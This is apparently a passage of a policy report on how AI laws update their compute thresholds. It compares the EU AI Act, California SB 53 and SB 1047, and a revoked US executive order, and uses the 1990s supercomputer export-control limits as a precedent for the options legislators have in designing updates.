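Later evidence has weakened the case for 10^26. Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers came to rely on post-training existing models with little compute, though they saw no sign of this at the time. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Under a 10^26 threshold, the Commission would have had to identify and designate the important models among these itself, with the same 36 people.

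Erben and colleagues also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. Each review would cover the number of models above the threshold and recent gains in capability and algorithmic efficiency. Because training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold that has to last six months must allow for compute roughly doubling. The Article 97 procedure would be barely fast enough for this schedule. If a review in January led to a delegated act in March, the new threshold would take effect in June. If Parliament or the Council wanted more time, it would take effect in September, after the July review had begun.

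Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities directly. It uses principal component analysis to reduce many benchmark scores to the few combinations that account for most of the differences between models. The Commission could use these to compare a new model with the most advanced ones. The method would identify a highly capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but only after training.

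### California's yearly recommendation

Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. A recommendation takes effect only if the legislature passes a new law, which it is not required to do.

An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendation. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California Legislature lists the power's removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

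They will at least have more evidence to work with. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send them a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must send a yearly summary of reports from employees. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see producing such evidence for later policy as SB 53's main purpose. But the evidence will be incomplete for reviewing the threshold, because developers must report incidents that involve frontier models but are only encouraged to report those that involve other foundation models. The state may therefore never learn of an incident involving a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which could show that the threshold was too high.

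California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. If legislators act on the first recommendation during 2027, the new definition will apply from January 2028. If a development makes the definition obsolete in February 2027, just after the first recommendation, and legislators wait for the next one, the new definition will apply from January 2029, almost two years later.

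Two routes are faster. An urgency law takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. The governor can also call a special session, and laws passed there take effect on the 91st day after it ends. An early version of SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0, so a two-thirds majority is possible, but lowering the threshold would be more controversial than passing a law with light requirements.

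If California changed the number in SB 53, New York and Illinois would each have to amend the similar laws it inspired there. A legislature can act quickly. New York revised the RAISE Act's definition in March 2026, nine months after passing the original and before the act had taken effect.

The table compares these arrangements with those in a vetoed California bill and a revoked federal order.

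| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | How | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, by delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Article 97 procedure | Usually three to six months after adoption |
| EU AI Act, by amendment | Parliament and Council | New legislation | About eight months for the 2026 changes |
| California SB 53 | Legislature and governor | New law | Normally until the following January |
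| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | State regulation | Never tried |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Department of Commerce | Federal regulation | Several months to several years |

SB 1047 would have let the agency change only the bill's compute thresholds. Changing the $100 million cost condition would have required a new law. The executive order gave the Department of Commerce more discretion. It told the department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to keep updating them, so the department could have chosen a different measure altogether. But the order was also easier to abolish than a statute, and President Trump revoked it with a signature.

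### How far capabilities move in the meantime

If a new definition takes effect L months after the event that made it necessary, a capability that doubles every T months grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L / T)

The table applies this to the doubling times of METR's time horizon.

| Doubling time | Delay of 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8× | 3.3× | 11× |
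| 131 days | 2.6× | 6.9× | 48× |
| 3.6 months | 3.2× | 10× | 102× |

L includes the time it takes to notice the problem and agree on a response. Almost 15 months passed between the planned briefing of EU governments in September 2025 and early December 2026. The objection period under Article 97 would have accounted for only three of those months. At these growth rates, the length of task that the best models can complete grew four- to sixteenfold over the 15 months.

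For a compute threshold, growth in the size of training runs and gains in efficiency matter more directly than the time horizon. Suppose a law applies 12 months after its threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run. If the largest run grows fivefold in that year, the threshold will be only a fiftieth of it when the law applies. If efficiency improves threefold, a threshold matched to a dangerous capability will be three times too high.

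Lawmakers can aim ahead by choosing a number for the date when the law will apply. This works only as well as their forecast.

### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has already tried to keep a fixed measure of computing power up to date, in its export controls on fast computers. The controls measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell a machine above a set limit to certain countries. Under the system President Clinton announced in 1995, the following limits applied to a group of about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India.

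| Announced | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limits stayed the same for almost four years while ordinary computers got faster. The government then raised them five times in 30 months. Soon after the first increase, Apple ran an advertisement showing its new Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks, and boasted that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. By 2002, the limit for military buyers was 95 times its original level. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Clinton administration had to keep revising the limits to avoid harming the American computer industry.

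Congress had slowed these changes. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before they sold these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. To raise that level, the president had to report to Congress and then wait 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

The deeper problem was the measure itself, which raising the limit did not fix. In December 2000, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. One reason they gave was that buyers could link many small computers, each below the limit, into a powerful cluster. The government raised the limit twice more but did not replace MTOPS until April 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision floating-point operations and gives more weight to the vector processors typical of specialised supercomputers.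 According to *Legal Considerations*, the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

The government could raise the number every few months once it decided to, but it took more than five years to replace the measure itself, which its own auditors had criticised. An AI law that lets a regulator change only the FLOP figure could also make the measure slow to replace, as SB 1047 might have done. This is less likely in the EU, which has the power to add benchmarks.

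The comparison is imperfect because training compute is usually secret, while anyone can look up a computer's speed. The computer limits also only had to rise, and manufacturers argued for each increase because they wanted to sell more machines. A threshold meant to catch dangerous AI models may have to fall. Few companies will lobby to lower it, although Anthropic has proposed doing so.

### Should changing the number be easy?

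The main argument for making definitions easy to update is that it helps keep them accurate. A regulator that can correct a threshold within months can start with a cautious guess, whereas a legislature that rarely returns to a subject has to choose a number that will stay right for years. *Legal Considerations* adds that agencies often have more expertise in a narrow field than legislators, who have to cover many other subjects.

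The main argument against letting an agency change the threshold is legal certainty. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before a training run, which then takes another two to six months. Suppose a company commits its chips to a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, expecting to stay below California's threshold. If an agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through the run, the company needs a release report it had not budgeted for, and under a stricter law it might have to do much more.

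Lawmakers can soften this by applying a new threshold only to training runs that start after a notice period. That protects developers but increases L. With three months' notice and a six-month run, a model trained under the old rule could appear nine months after the change. Erben and colleagues also propose that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds, so that developers can plan for the likely range, and allow emergency changes after an unexpected breakthrough.

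A second objection is that the choice of number is political. Whoever sets it decides which companies face costly duties and which risks the public bears. The EU deals with this by giving elected politicians a veto over the Commission. Congress can't copy that arrangement exactly, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single house may not veto an executive decision. To overturn an agency's rule, both houses have to pass a measure and send it to the president.

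Easy updating may also invite lobbying, since every review gives companies another chance to ask for a more favourable threshold. They could also release or withhold information to influence the result, or time a large training run just before a review. Keeping the decision in the legislature doesn't avoid this problem. While SB 53 was in the legislature, opposition helped raise its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. France and Germany argued for a higher EU threshold on behalf of their own companies, not because the models had become safer. Lobbying is easier to resist if the law states what the threshold is for and requires the regulator to publish its evidence for any change. In 2002, the auditors criticised the last increase in the computer limit as poorly justified, in a report called *More Thorough Analysis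 Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls*.

### What American agencies may decide

If Congress gave a federal agency power over the definition, the agency would normally have to publish a proposed change, invite comments, respond to them and then wait 30 to 60 days before the final rule took effect. This takes several months at best and sometimes several years. If a rule is economically significant, White House review typically adds a few more months.

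An agency can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for an interim rule that restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also write a shorter procedure or a deadline into the law.

Courts may be a bigger obstacle than procedure. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010, the Department of Energy decided the term covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower wasn't small, and lost because the court deferred to the department. Today, a court would probably decide for itself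 which reading fits the law better.

The same could happen to a law that regulated "frontier models" without specifying who sets the threshold. Congress can avoid the problem by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term and update the definition. But if the authorisation covers only a compute threshold, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when compute is no longer a useful one.

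A very broad authorisation is also open to challenge in court. The Constitution bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to agencies, though Congress currently only has to give them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for breaking this rule only twice, both times in 1935. But in a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and leave only the details to agencies. Under the newer major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. A law is safest against these challenges if it states its purpose, names the agency and lists the measures that agency may use. These challenges concern federal agencies, and the states have their own rules on delegation.

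### Formulas, expiry dates and compulsory reviews

An automatic formula avoids most of these problems. If the law sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, legislators have made the policy decision and the regulator only has to fill in a figure. Erben and colleagues see three drawbacks: developers can't be sure what the threshold will be next year, leading companies could influence it through what they disclose, and it doesn't respond to gains in efficiency. A formula also fixes the direction in which the threshold can move. The one above can only rise as training runs grow, even if new methods make small models dangerous.

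If a definition expires after two years unless the legislature renews it, supporters and opponents both have to return to the subject. But they may fail to agree, and the duties that depend on the definition would then disappear, perhaps just when they matter most. Legislators might also renew the old threshold without examining it. Under SB 1047, by contrast, the original threshold would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a new one. This would have avoided a gap in the law, but the agency could have kept an obsolete threshold by doing nothing.

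A compulsory review is milder than either. California requires a review every year, but the reviewer cannot change the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold but has no deadline for doing so. A law could combine the two by requiring the regulator to confirm or change the threshold by a fixed date each year and publish its reasons. The regulator could still make a bad decision, but if it made none by the deadline, the law could apply a fallback chosen in advance, such as a threshold that developers already know from another jurisdiction.
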